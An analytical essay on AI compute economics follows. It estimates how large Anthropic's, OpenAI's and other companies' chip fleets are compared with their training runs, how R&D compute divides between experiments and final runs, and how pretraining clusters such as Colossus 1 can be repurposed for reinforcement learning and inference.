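Broad supply agreements are also much larger than the firm orders placed under them. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described an agreement with OpenAI for 10 gigawatts of custom chips by 2029, of which 1.3 gigawatts, for 2027, were a contractual commitment. Meta expected to deploy 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and had ordered the first one. If additional compute stopped being worth its cost, the two companies would presumably try to cut the 10.7 gigawatts without firm orders first (8.7 for OpenAI and 2 for Meta). At Colossus 2's ratio of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt,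 that would be about 17 million H100-equivalents.

Lenders commit money in steps too. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first part, $35 billion for a gigawatt that Anthropic was already deploying, closed in June 2026. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would generally prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before deciding on the next one. They can stop after any step, but the chips it financed will already be installed.

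Large sites open one building at a time, so their capacity grows over years. Epoch AI's timeline for Google's site in Fort Wayne, Indiana, begins in September 2024. Epoch AI projects that the site will have its first 180,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 1.4 million in April 2028. OpenAI's site in Abilene filled faster, going from no working chips in June 2025 to about 250,000 H100-equivalents that December and 510,000 the following May.

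Suppose every AI company had stopped starting new sites at the end of 2025. Fort Wayne, Hyperion, New Carlisle and OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates were already under way. If their owners completed them as planned, these four alone would add about 8.3 million H100-equivalents by the spring of 2028, more than half of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The owners could still leave some of the later buildings empty, since they probably hadn't ordered all the chips before 2026.

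Chip manufacturing capacity takes even longer to change. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing plant takes about two years and a new plant takes four to five. If a chipmaker committed to a new factory in 2025 because of the AI boom, the factory would start producing around 2030, even if pretraining had stalled by then.

### One company's fleet against one training run

Anthropic is a useful example because its December disclosures give an idea of the size of its runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 100 days is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. At 30% utilization, the whole fleet would perform

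(1.19 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Over 100 days, the fleet could supply about 30 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size, spread over the same 100 days, would occupy about 39,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the fleet. Epoch AI's 90% range for the fleet is 842,000 to 1,717,000 H100-equivalents, which gives a multiple of 22 to 44.

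The answer changes a great deal with the other assumptions:

| Share of the fleet moved | Utilization | Length of run | FLOP | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 200 days | 8.1 × 10^27 | 81 |
| 100% | 30% | 100 days | 3.1 × 10^27 | 31 |
| 50% | 30% | 100 days | 1.5 × 10^27 | 15 |
| 25% | 30% | 100 days | 7.6 × 10^26 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 30% | 100 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 20% | 50 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 |

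The figure of 30 is best read as an upper limit on what Anthropic could have done with that fleet in 100 days. To reach it, the company would have had to shut down Claude for its customers, halt all its other research, and run a single job across several kinds of chips in different places. In the bottom row, a company that can spare only a tenth of its chips for 50 days, and uses them inefficiently, has no headroom. Training with 8-bit numbers could at most double the figure in each row.

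The margin depends as much on the choice of training run as on the choice of fleet. The largest run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's whole December 2025 fleet could have done about six times that in 100 days, but only twice Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's January run. That fleet is now out of date, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the fleet has tripled since December 2025, a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would take up about a sixth of it for 100 days.

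The ratios are much larger for the whole world. On the same assumptions, the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 could have performed 3 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which is 60 to 80 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

A single site is a more realistic unit of comparison because distant data centers may not be able to share a training run. Colossus 2 could perform about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, nearly eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. Hyperion, at its planned size, could perform about 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time.

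### When the fleet grows and the runs don't

Before a stall, training runs and chip fleets grow together. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the world's stock of chips. Companies could sustain this only by giving each run a larger share of their chips or by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published when Colossus 2 was still under construction, calculated that on this trend the largest run two years later might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A site like Hyperion is the right size for such a run but much larger than a 10^26 FLOP run would need.

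Starting from Anthropic's fleet of December 2025 and tripling it every year gives the following ceilings:

| Years later | Fleet (H100-equivalents) | Ceiling if the run stays at 10^26 FLOP | Ceiling if the run grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 million | 31 times the run | 31 times the run |
| 1 | 3.6 million | 92 | 18 |
| 2 | 10.7 million | 275 | 11 |
| 3 | 32 million | 824 | 6.6 |

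The ratio of installed AI compute to the largest training run, which caps the overhang, would roughly triple each year if training runs stopped growing. If runs kept growing at their previous rate, the ratio would shrink, and after seven years a single run would need all the installed compute.

Growth in the first year is much safer to assume than growth in the third. Most chips that will arrive within a year are already on order, and the buildings for them are going up. The size of the fleet by the third year depends on orders that companies would have to place during the stall, and they would have good reason to place those orders in a relative stall but little reason in a general one.

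In 2025, OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million, while GPT-5, its main release of the year, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Unless OpenAI trained an unreleased model with more compute than GPT-4.5, the ratio of its fleet to its largest training run rose about 4.5-fold.

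## How much of a lab's compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs?

When a training run occupies only a small part of a lab's fleet, most of the other chips are serving customers or doing research. This split matters for an overhang because a lab can pause research more easily than it can turn away paying customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs that produced its released models.

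### What the rest of the compute does

A final training run includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Before starting one, researchers do scaling experiments, training a series of smaller models with a new recipe to check whether its advantage lasts as the models grow. Labs also use existing models to write synthetic training data for later models, such as practice problems and worked solutions. Some training runs fail, and some finished models are never released publicly. Employees and AI agents also use models inside the company to write code and do research.

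Company accounts usually group experiments and final training runs under R&D compute and list only the compute used to serve customers separately. Outsiders can estimate the cost of the final runs and subtract it, but the remainder includes synthetic data generation, abandoned models and some internal use as well as experiments.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a fuller breakdown, but its figures are forecasts of how a leading company will divide its compute, not measurements. It forecasts 35% for experiments, 20% for synthetic data, 5% to 10% for running AI researchers, and about 20% each for training runs and serving customers.

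### Converting FLOP into dollars

Companies sometimes disclose what they spend on compute, while outsiders usually estimate the size of a training run in FLOP. Denain and Wu convert one into the other with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in parentheses is the number of FLOP that one chip performs in an hour. The reference chip is Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 25% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours, or $225 million at $2 per chip-hour.

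Neither utilization nor price is known exactly. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% utilization and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00, so the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP because much of the time goes to generating rollouts, which uses the chips less efficiently. At 10% utilization and $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost about $560 million. The article gives the range for reinforcement learning utilization as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Which range is used matters more for models that had a lot of reinforcement learning.

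To see how these uncertainties combine, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time, they used the same price and utilization for every model, reasoning that market conditions affect all models alike. This keeps the error bars wide because errors in these values can't cancel out across models.

### Three companies

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
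|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For OpenAI, Epoch AI counted the models released between April 2024 and March 2025 but not the trial runs that preceded them. The total spent on training and research compute is less certain. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts, which makes $4 billion. But Epoch AI puts OpenAI's whole cloud bill for the year at $6.8 billion, which leaves $5 billion after the reported $1.8 billion for inference. If the true figure was $4 billion, final runs would account for 12% of it.

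MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, had to disclose their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched the spending to models released one quarter later, because a company pays for research months before the model comes out.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this is probably too low because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Epoch AI also reports elsewhere that MiniMax's R&D compute was $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost exactly the sum that Denain and Wu assign to twelve months. If the nine-month period is correct, a full year's spending would have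 been higher and the share nearer 17%.

Several of these errors would have to skew the estimates in the same direction for final runs to reach half of R&D compute at any of the three companies. Assuming that the shares still hold in late 2026 is riskier. Reinforcement learning counts toward final runs, and labs do far more of it now, which would raise final runs' share. But fleets have grown faster than many of the largest runs, which would lower it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $225 million per 10^26 FLOP, even a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost less than 5% of that.

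Denain and Wu also warn that their percentages measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs crash, researchers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between jobs. If experiments achieved half the utilization of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending.

For estimating an overhang, the share of spending is the better guide. Chips that a company moves from experiments to a final run will work at that run's higher utilization, so the estimate should depend on how many chip-hours the experiments occupy. Spending tracks chip-hours well if the price per hour is steady, but sometimes it changes. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic attributed a drop in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute.

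### Anthropic's disclosures

According to Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, which draws on press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. R&D therefore made up 60% of its compute spending, compared with about 74% at OpenAI in 2024, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, which had very little revenue.

One might expect research to lose ground as a company gains customers. Anthropic's newer figures don't show this. They come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, more than three times what it earned in all of 2025. Yet Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing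 shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion compute bill still went to R&D, and that Anthropic needed less than a third of it to serve customers. (The company has also signed contracts for far more chips than it uses now.)

These figures don't separate final runs from experiments, but they allow a rough estimate. At $225 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have accounted for at most about 5% of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in those six months. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the company's 2026 models used less compute than that. All final runs together must have taken a larger share, since Anthropic trained several models and the largest may have used considerably more.

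Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its R&D compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly disclose this division so that outsiders can follow the pace of AI development. The company's first snapshot covers July 13 to 20, 2026. Safety work took about 6% of R&D compute that week and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are shares of R&D compute, not of the whole fleet, and they may overlap because AI agents can do safety research too.

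A single week may be unrepresentative, particularly if a large training run started or ended around then. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so 6% of the compute doesn't mean 6% of the effort. The same applies to AI-driven research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The August figure is about twice the share of compute that AI-driven research used in July, perhaps because people still direct the jobs that need the most compute.

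### What experiments buy

Finding a new method can take very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) took 36 pretraining techniques used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 30% utilization could perform in a day and a half.

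About half of the 36 techniques could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. A quarter needed almost no FLOP. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so they can be checked without training a whole model, although testing them can still require many chips at once.

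However, among techniques that did need substantial compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s running for roughly six weeks. Anthropic's December 2025 fleet could have run more than a thousand projects of that size at once.

Barnett's totals cover only published experiments, so they miss failed attempts, much of the later testing at larger scale, and whatever closed labs such as OpenAI invented for themselves. The totals are good evidence that a small team can come up with an important idea, but weaker evidence that it can determine which of many ideas is worth a billion-dollar run.

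Some experiments may need to be large, because some methods show most of their advantage only at scale. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested gave a total gain of less than 10 times, and adding others from the literature still left it below 100 times.

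Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. When they extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, they could account for a total 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

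The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so a small error in the slope of the scaling law becomes a large one when extrapolated to frontier scale. The transformer was also already ahead at small scale, so a modest test would have been enough to notice its advantage.

Suppose a new method only matches the old one at 10^20 FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^26 FLOP it would be 64 times as efficient. A lab that tested it only at 10^20 FLOP would see no benefit and might drop it. A test at 10^23 FLOP would show an eightfold advantage and use a thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. A lab with a lot of compute for experiments can run many tests of that size without knowing beforehand which methods will succeed.

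### Pausing experiments to enlarge a final run

OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024 cost about 10 times as much as its final training runs. The ratio was about 8 at Z.ai and 4 at MiniMax. If a lab already knew which method it wanted, it could use its experiment chips for a single large run.

Those multiples assume that the lab gives up experiments for a whole year. In 100 days, R&D chips costing $5 billion a year would supply about $1.4 billion of compute, nearly three times what OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024. The increase would be larger relative to any single run, or if the pause came late in the year, when the fleet had grown. OpenAI could therefore have made its final run several times larger without taking any chips away from customers. Adding the customers' chips would have raised the total by only about a third.

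In practice a lab would keep some research going. If Anthropic's compute split in July is typical, exempting safety work from the pause would reduce the R&D compute available for the large run by only 6%. The lab would also need experiments to work out how to set up the large run, so it could pause most of them only after that was settled.

A lab that copies a method can skip many of the experiments needed to find it and spend more of its R&D compute on final runs. It may learn what works from publications, rumors or training on another model's output. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs is consistent with this explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, which is evidence against it, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

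### What a stall frees for research

If pretraining stalls, a lab that cancels a larger training run can spend that compute on experiments instead, including the search for a successor to pretraining.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes the link between experiments and progress with an equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, E is experiment compute, and β and λ are positive constants. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, so experiment compute has to keep growing to sustain the same percentage rate of progress. The model leaves out researchers, on the assumption that compute is the main bottleneck.

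Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI itself accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, once one counts the extra compute that Anthropic gave its researchers. METR had attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55, multiplied by R&D compute to the power 0.45.

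Canceling final runs has a modest benefit in this model if we replace R&D compute with experiment compute. If final runs take 10% of R&D compute, canceling all of them increases experiment compute by 11% and speeds up progress by 5%. Even if progress were directly proportional to experiment compute, the gain would be only 11%.

The effect grows if the stall lasts. Suppose that R&D compute triples every year, and that final runs start at 10% of it and would have grown fivefold a year without the stall:

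| Years into the stall | Extra experiment compute, compared with no stall | Extra speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 86% | 32% |

In the same model, tripling all R&D compute while holding labor constant speeds up progress by 64%. A lab's search for a successor would therefore depend much more on whether it kept adding chips than on the chips it freed up by not training a bigger model. A stall that scared investors into canceling new data centers could easily slow the search.

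The model treats all experiment compute alike, which probably understates the value of the compute freed by canceling a training run. The same 10^26 FLOP is enough for 100 tests of 10^24 FLOP or ten of 10^25, which are large enough to reveal advantages that small experiments miss. The freed chips can also run more AI agents, which adds research labor. Larger experiments and more agents could both help researchers find a successor method sooner, though that wouldn't necessarily make progress smoother.

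## Can clusters built for pretraining do reinforcement learning and inference?

A company that cancels a large pretraining run can mostly reuse the hardware for reinforcement learning or for serving customers. The same accelerators can do all three jobs, and a network fast enough for pretraining is more than fast enough for the other two. But generating text uses only a small fraction of a chip's computing speed, and reinforcement learning needs some things that a pretraining cluster may lack, such as CPUs on which a model can practice programming.

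### What each job needs

During pretraining, thousands of chips work on a single calculation. Each group of chips processes a different part of the text, and the groups have to combine their results at every update before any can continue, so one slow link or crashed server can hold up the whole cluster. By contrast, copies of a model that serve customers exchange nothing with one another.

Reinforcement learning combines inference, in which the model generates rollouts (attempts at tasks), with training, which then adjusts the model's weights (parameters).

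| | Pretraining | Generating rollouts | Updating weights in reinforcement learning | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on speed | Calculation | Memory bandwidth | Calculation | Memory bandwidth when writing, calculation when reading prompts |
| Contents of memory | Weights and training data for each weight | Weights and a cache for each rollout | Same as pretraining | Weights and a cache for each conversation |
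| Fast links needed | Across the whole cluster | Among the chips that hold one copy | Across the training chips | Among the chips that hold one copy |
| Effect of a failed server | The run stops or waits | A few rollouts are lost | The update stops or waits | Requests go to another server |
| Location | One site, or a few with very good links | Anywhere that new weights can reach quickly | Same as pretraining | Sometimes in the customer's own country |

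Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store gradients and running averages of past gradients as well as the parameters themselves. Inference needs only one or two bytes per parameter, plus the caches. A cluster that can train a model therefore has enough total memory to run many copies of it, though that memory is not always where the copies need it.

### One step of reinforcement learning

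*DORA* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system, divides each step into three stages: generating rollouts, scoring them and training on them. The trainer then has to send the new weights back to the chips that generate rollouts.

Suppose a company is training a model on mathematics. The rollout chips generate several attempts at each problem. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 attempts as a typical batch for a model with 32 billion parameters, which could be 1,000 problems with eight attempts each. A grader then scores the attempts, which takes almost no time if it only compares each answer with a known one or runs a small scoring model. Scoring takes longer for programming tasks, where the grader has to run the code. The model may also have run dozens of commands before finishing its attempt.

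The trainer compares the attempts at each problem with one another. If two of the eight succeeded, the update makes the tokens in those two more likely and the tokens in the other six less likely. The rollout chips then load the new weights and start the next batch.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the usual two FLOP per parameter to generate each token and six to train on it, plus two more if a reference copy of the model also processes the rollout. Generation is therefore at most a quarter of the arithmetic, but it takes most of the time. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured it at 65% to 72% of each step. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it took 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per rollout, and over 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more. If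 generation does a quarter of the arithmetic in 70% of the time, the chips perform about one-seventh as many FLOP per second during generation as in the rest of the step.

### Why generating text uses chips poorly

A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the weights from its memory again. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses a standard approximation for how long this takes:

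time per token ≈ max(bytes read / memory bandwidth, FLOP / calculating speed)

An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory and perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit floating-point operations a second, or about 295 operations for each byte read. Generating a single sequence takes only one operation per byte, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and each token needs two operations per weight.

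The remedy is to write many sequences at once, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for all the sequences. Take a model with 30 billion parameters, which fills 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory:

| Sequences at once | Time to read the weights | Time to calculate | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.3% |
| 32 | 17.9 ms | 1.9 ms | 11% |
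| 128 | 17.9 ms | 7.8 ms | 43% |
| 295 | 17.9 ms | 17.9 ms | 100% |

This leaves out the cache, where the chip stores intermediate results for every token already in a sequence. If the cache takes 0.25 MB per token, a plausible size for such a model, the remaining 20 GB can hold 80,000 tokens. That is only about 270 tokens for each of 295 sequences, or five rollouts of 16,000 tokens each.

Spreading the model over a server with eight H100s leaves 580 GB for the cache, enough for 145 such rollouts. But each rollout has its own cache, and the chips have to read all the caches for every token. When the memory is full, reading takes about 24 ms and calculating takes only 1 or 2 ms, so the chips run at less than a tenth of their peak speed.

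Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token. Different sequences use different weights, so the chips still read nearly all the weights but do less arithmetic per sequence. If each token uses a twentieth of the weights, the threshold rises from about 295 sequences to about 5,900.

Speculative decoding also helps. A quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses together, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. In the two setups that *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* tested, this made generation 1.54 and 1.77 times as fast and whole training steps 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast.

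The low speeds are consistent with the lower utilization that Denain and Wu assumed for reinforcement learning. A cluster that moves from pretraining at 30% utilization to reinforcement learning at 10%, both within their ranges, performs a third as many FLOP per hour. The move can still be worthwhile, as it was for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

### Training and generating at the same time

In the simplest arrangement, the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and training on them. This wastes time because some rollouts are much longer than others, and training can't begin until the longest one ends. *History Rhymes* reports a measurement in which the first GPU to finish its rollouts sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage.

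Asynchronous training does both jobs at once. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), one pool of chips generates rollouts continuously and another trains on whichever ones are ready. The rollout chips pause only to install new weights. If one pool is too small, however, the other has to wait for it. In a test on four H100s, *CTRL* (2026) found that the chips were active 83% of the time when two generated and two trained, and 96% of the time when all four ran both jobs together. (An active chip may still be working at a few percent of its peak speed.)

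Rollouts can go stale. The trainer may update the weights several times before a long rollout finishes, so it ends up training the current model on an older version's output. *GAC* (2026) treats this as a source of training instability. *DORA* sets a limit, K, on how many versions old a rollout may be. If K is 2 and the trainer has reached version 10, it can use rollouts from version 8 onwards.

The trainer can also correct for the difference between the versions. If the older model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token counts 1.5 times as much in the update. The correction works less well the further apart the two models are, because a few tokens with very large ratios can dominate the update. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released model whose developers used both a limit and a correction. Their trainer also used the stalest rollouts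 first, before they expired.

### How far apart the machines can be

Once the two pools are separate, they don't need to be in the same building. *AuroraRL* (2026) explains why placing them apart is easier than spreading pretraining over several regions. Pretraining sites have to exchange gradients, the adjustments to the model's weights that each group of chips computes, while rollout sites only need to receive new weights from a central trainer.

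The amount of data is also much smaller. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the gradients of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 128 GB. Its weights take up 64 GB as 16-bit numbers, and most of them stay the same from one training step to the next because reinforcement learning adjusts them so little. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight near 0.5 can change only in increments of about 0.004, so an adjustment of 0.00001 is lost to rounding. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, in which small adjustments add up. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models and training for other firms, says the changed part is 3% to 5% of the whole, which for this model would be about 2 to 3 GB.

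Even sending all the weights doesn't have to take long. *TensorHub* (2026) tested a trainer in one data center and rollout chips in another. With ordinary transfers, each rollout GPU waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. When one copy of the model received the weights first and passed them on to the other copies, only its two GPUs had to wait for the link between the data centers, and they waited 2.5 seconds. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* puts the time to update rollout clusters around the world at a few minutes.

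Fireworks AI has a commercial interest in the claim that reinforcement learning doesn't need a giant cluster, but one of its customers, Cursor, has trained a large model without one. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* describes reinforcement learning across several regions for the company's coding model. According to Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*, the model has just over a trillion parameters, and training used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four, with weights sent to Fireworks AI through standard cloud storage.

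If generation takes 70% of the chip time, a reinforcement learning run on 100,000 chips could place roughly 70,000 of them away from the trainer. The other 30,000 would still need fast links to one another. The split depends on rollout length and chip type, but reinforcement learning can generally use scattered chips that would be little help to a pretraining run.

### What a converted cluster wastes and what it lacks

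When a pretraining cluster runs inference, the largest waste is in the network. The links and switches that join thousands of servers are expensive, and inference uses them very little.

A remote site is less of a handicap. Fireworks AI lists a delay of 145 milliseconds for its rollout cluster in Frankfurt, the most distant in its example. A reply of 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second takes ten seconds, so most customers would hardly notice the delay, though it would matter for live conversation. Legal rules can be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says that customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need their data processed in their own region. A data center in Indiana can't do that for a European bank. Rollouts have no customers with such requirements, so they suit a remote site.

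A pretraining cluster may have too few CPUs for reinforcement learning. Cursor has a platform that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments, in which its model edits files and runs programs. The servers in a pretraining cluster contain some CPUs, but their designers had no reason to include enough for this many environments. The owner can rent more CPUs elsewhere because the model and the environments exchange mostly text, and Cursor's four separate regions suggest that this works.

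Memory is harder to add. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB, while a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB even at one byte per parameter. The owner would have to split each copy across servers, and the links between servers are slower than those inside one. A newer Blackwell rack connects 72 chips with about 14,000 GB in total, easily enough for such a model. Older clusters therefore suit smaller models best.

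A company with several types of chip also needs software that can move work between them. Anthropic has a system that assigns jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. The company says this took years of significant investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A firm without such a system could have plenty of suitable chips and still be slow to use them.

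### Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, to train and run its Grok models. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all of the site's capacity within the month, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts. It raised its customers' usage limits the same day. The company's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that the chips would be used for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

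SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), this also covered part of Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 GPUs. The price is about $5.30 per GPU-hour, well above the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed. It is higher partly because Colossus 2 has newer and faster chips, but Epoch AI also thought that Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

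Anthropic evidently found the capacity useful, because by October it had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. The deal calls for payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

Accounts differ on why SpaceX gave up the site. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, reported for Bloomberg that the company had wanted to train its most advanced models on three campuses at once. An aging network, a mixture of chip generations and delays on the links between Colossus 1 and the other two campuses, which were more than 10 miles away, made this difficult.

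Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes xAI's low utilization mostly to the cluster's mix of chips. Citing the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, it lists about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 much faster GB200s, and says that xAI's utilization was only 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. In a synchronized training run, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones.

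The mixture of chips alone can't explain a figure as low as 11%. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all 220,000 chips had worked at the speed of an H100, the site would have lost about a quarter of its capacity, enough to lower utilization from 40% to 30% but not to 11%. The network probably accounts for some of the rest of the gap. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) interprets the 11% as a sign of weak demand for Grok, with racks standing idle. The published figures don't show whether chips sat idle (low occupancy) or ran inefficiently (low utilization).

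On either account, a cluster that worked badly for its original purpose was valuable to another company for inference, and it changed hands within weeks. SpaceX told US securities regulators that if Anthropic left, it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX said this during a severe shortage of compute, so it is better evidence about a relative stall than about a general one. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

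### The giant supercomputers planned around 2024

Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it had built a huge supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) reports what happened next, as told by an engineer who worked on Microsoft's training clusters at the time. OpenAI used the machine's full capacity for one very large model, evidently GPT-4.5. The run was exhausting because most of the hardware was new and failed in ways nobody had seen before, so specialists had to watch it around the clock. The model cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from developers in July 2025. Lockwood infers from the timing that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older machine.

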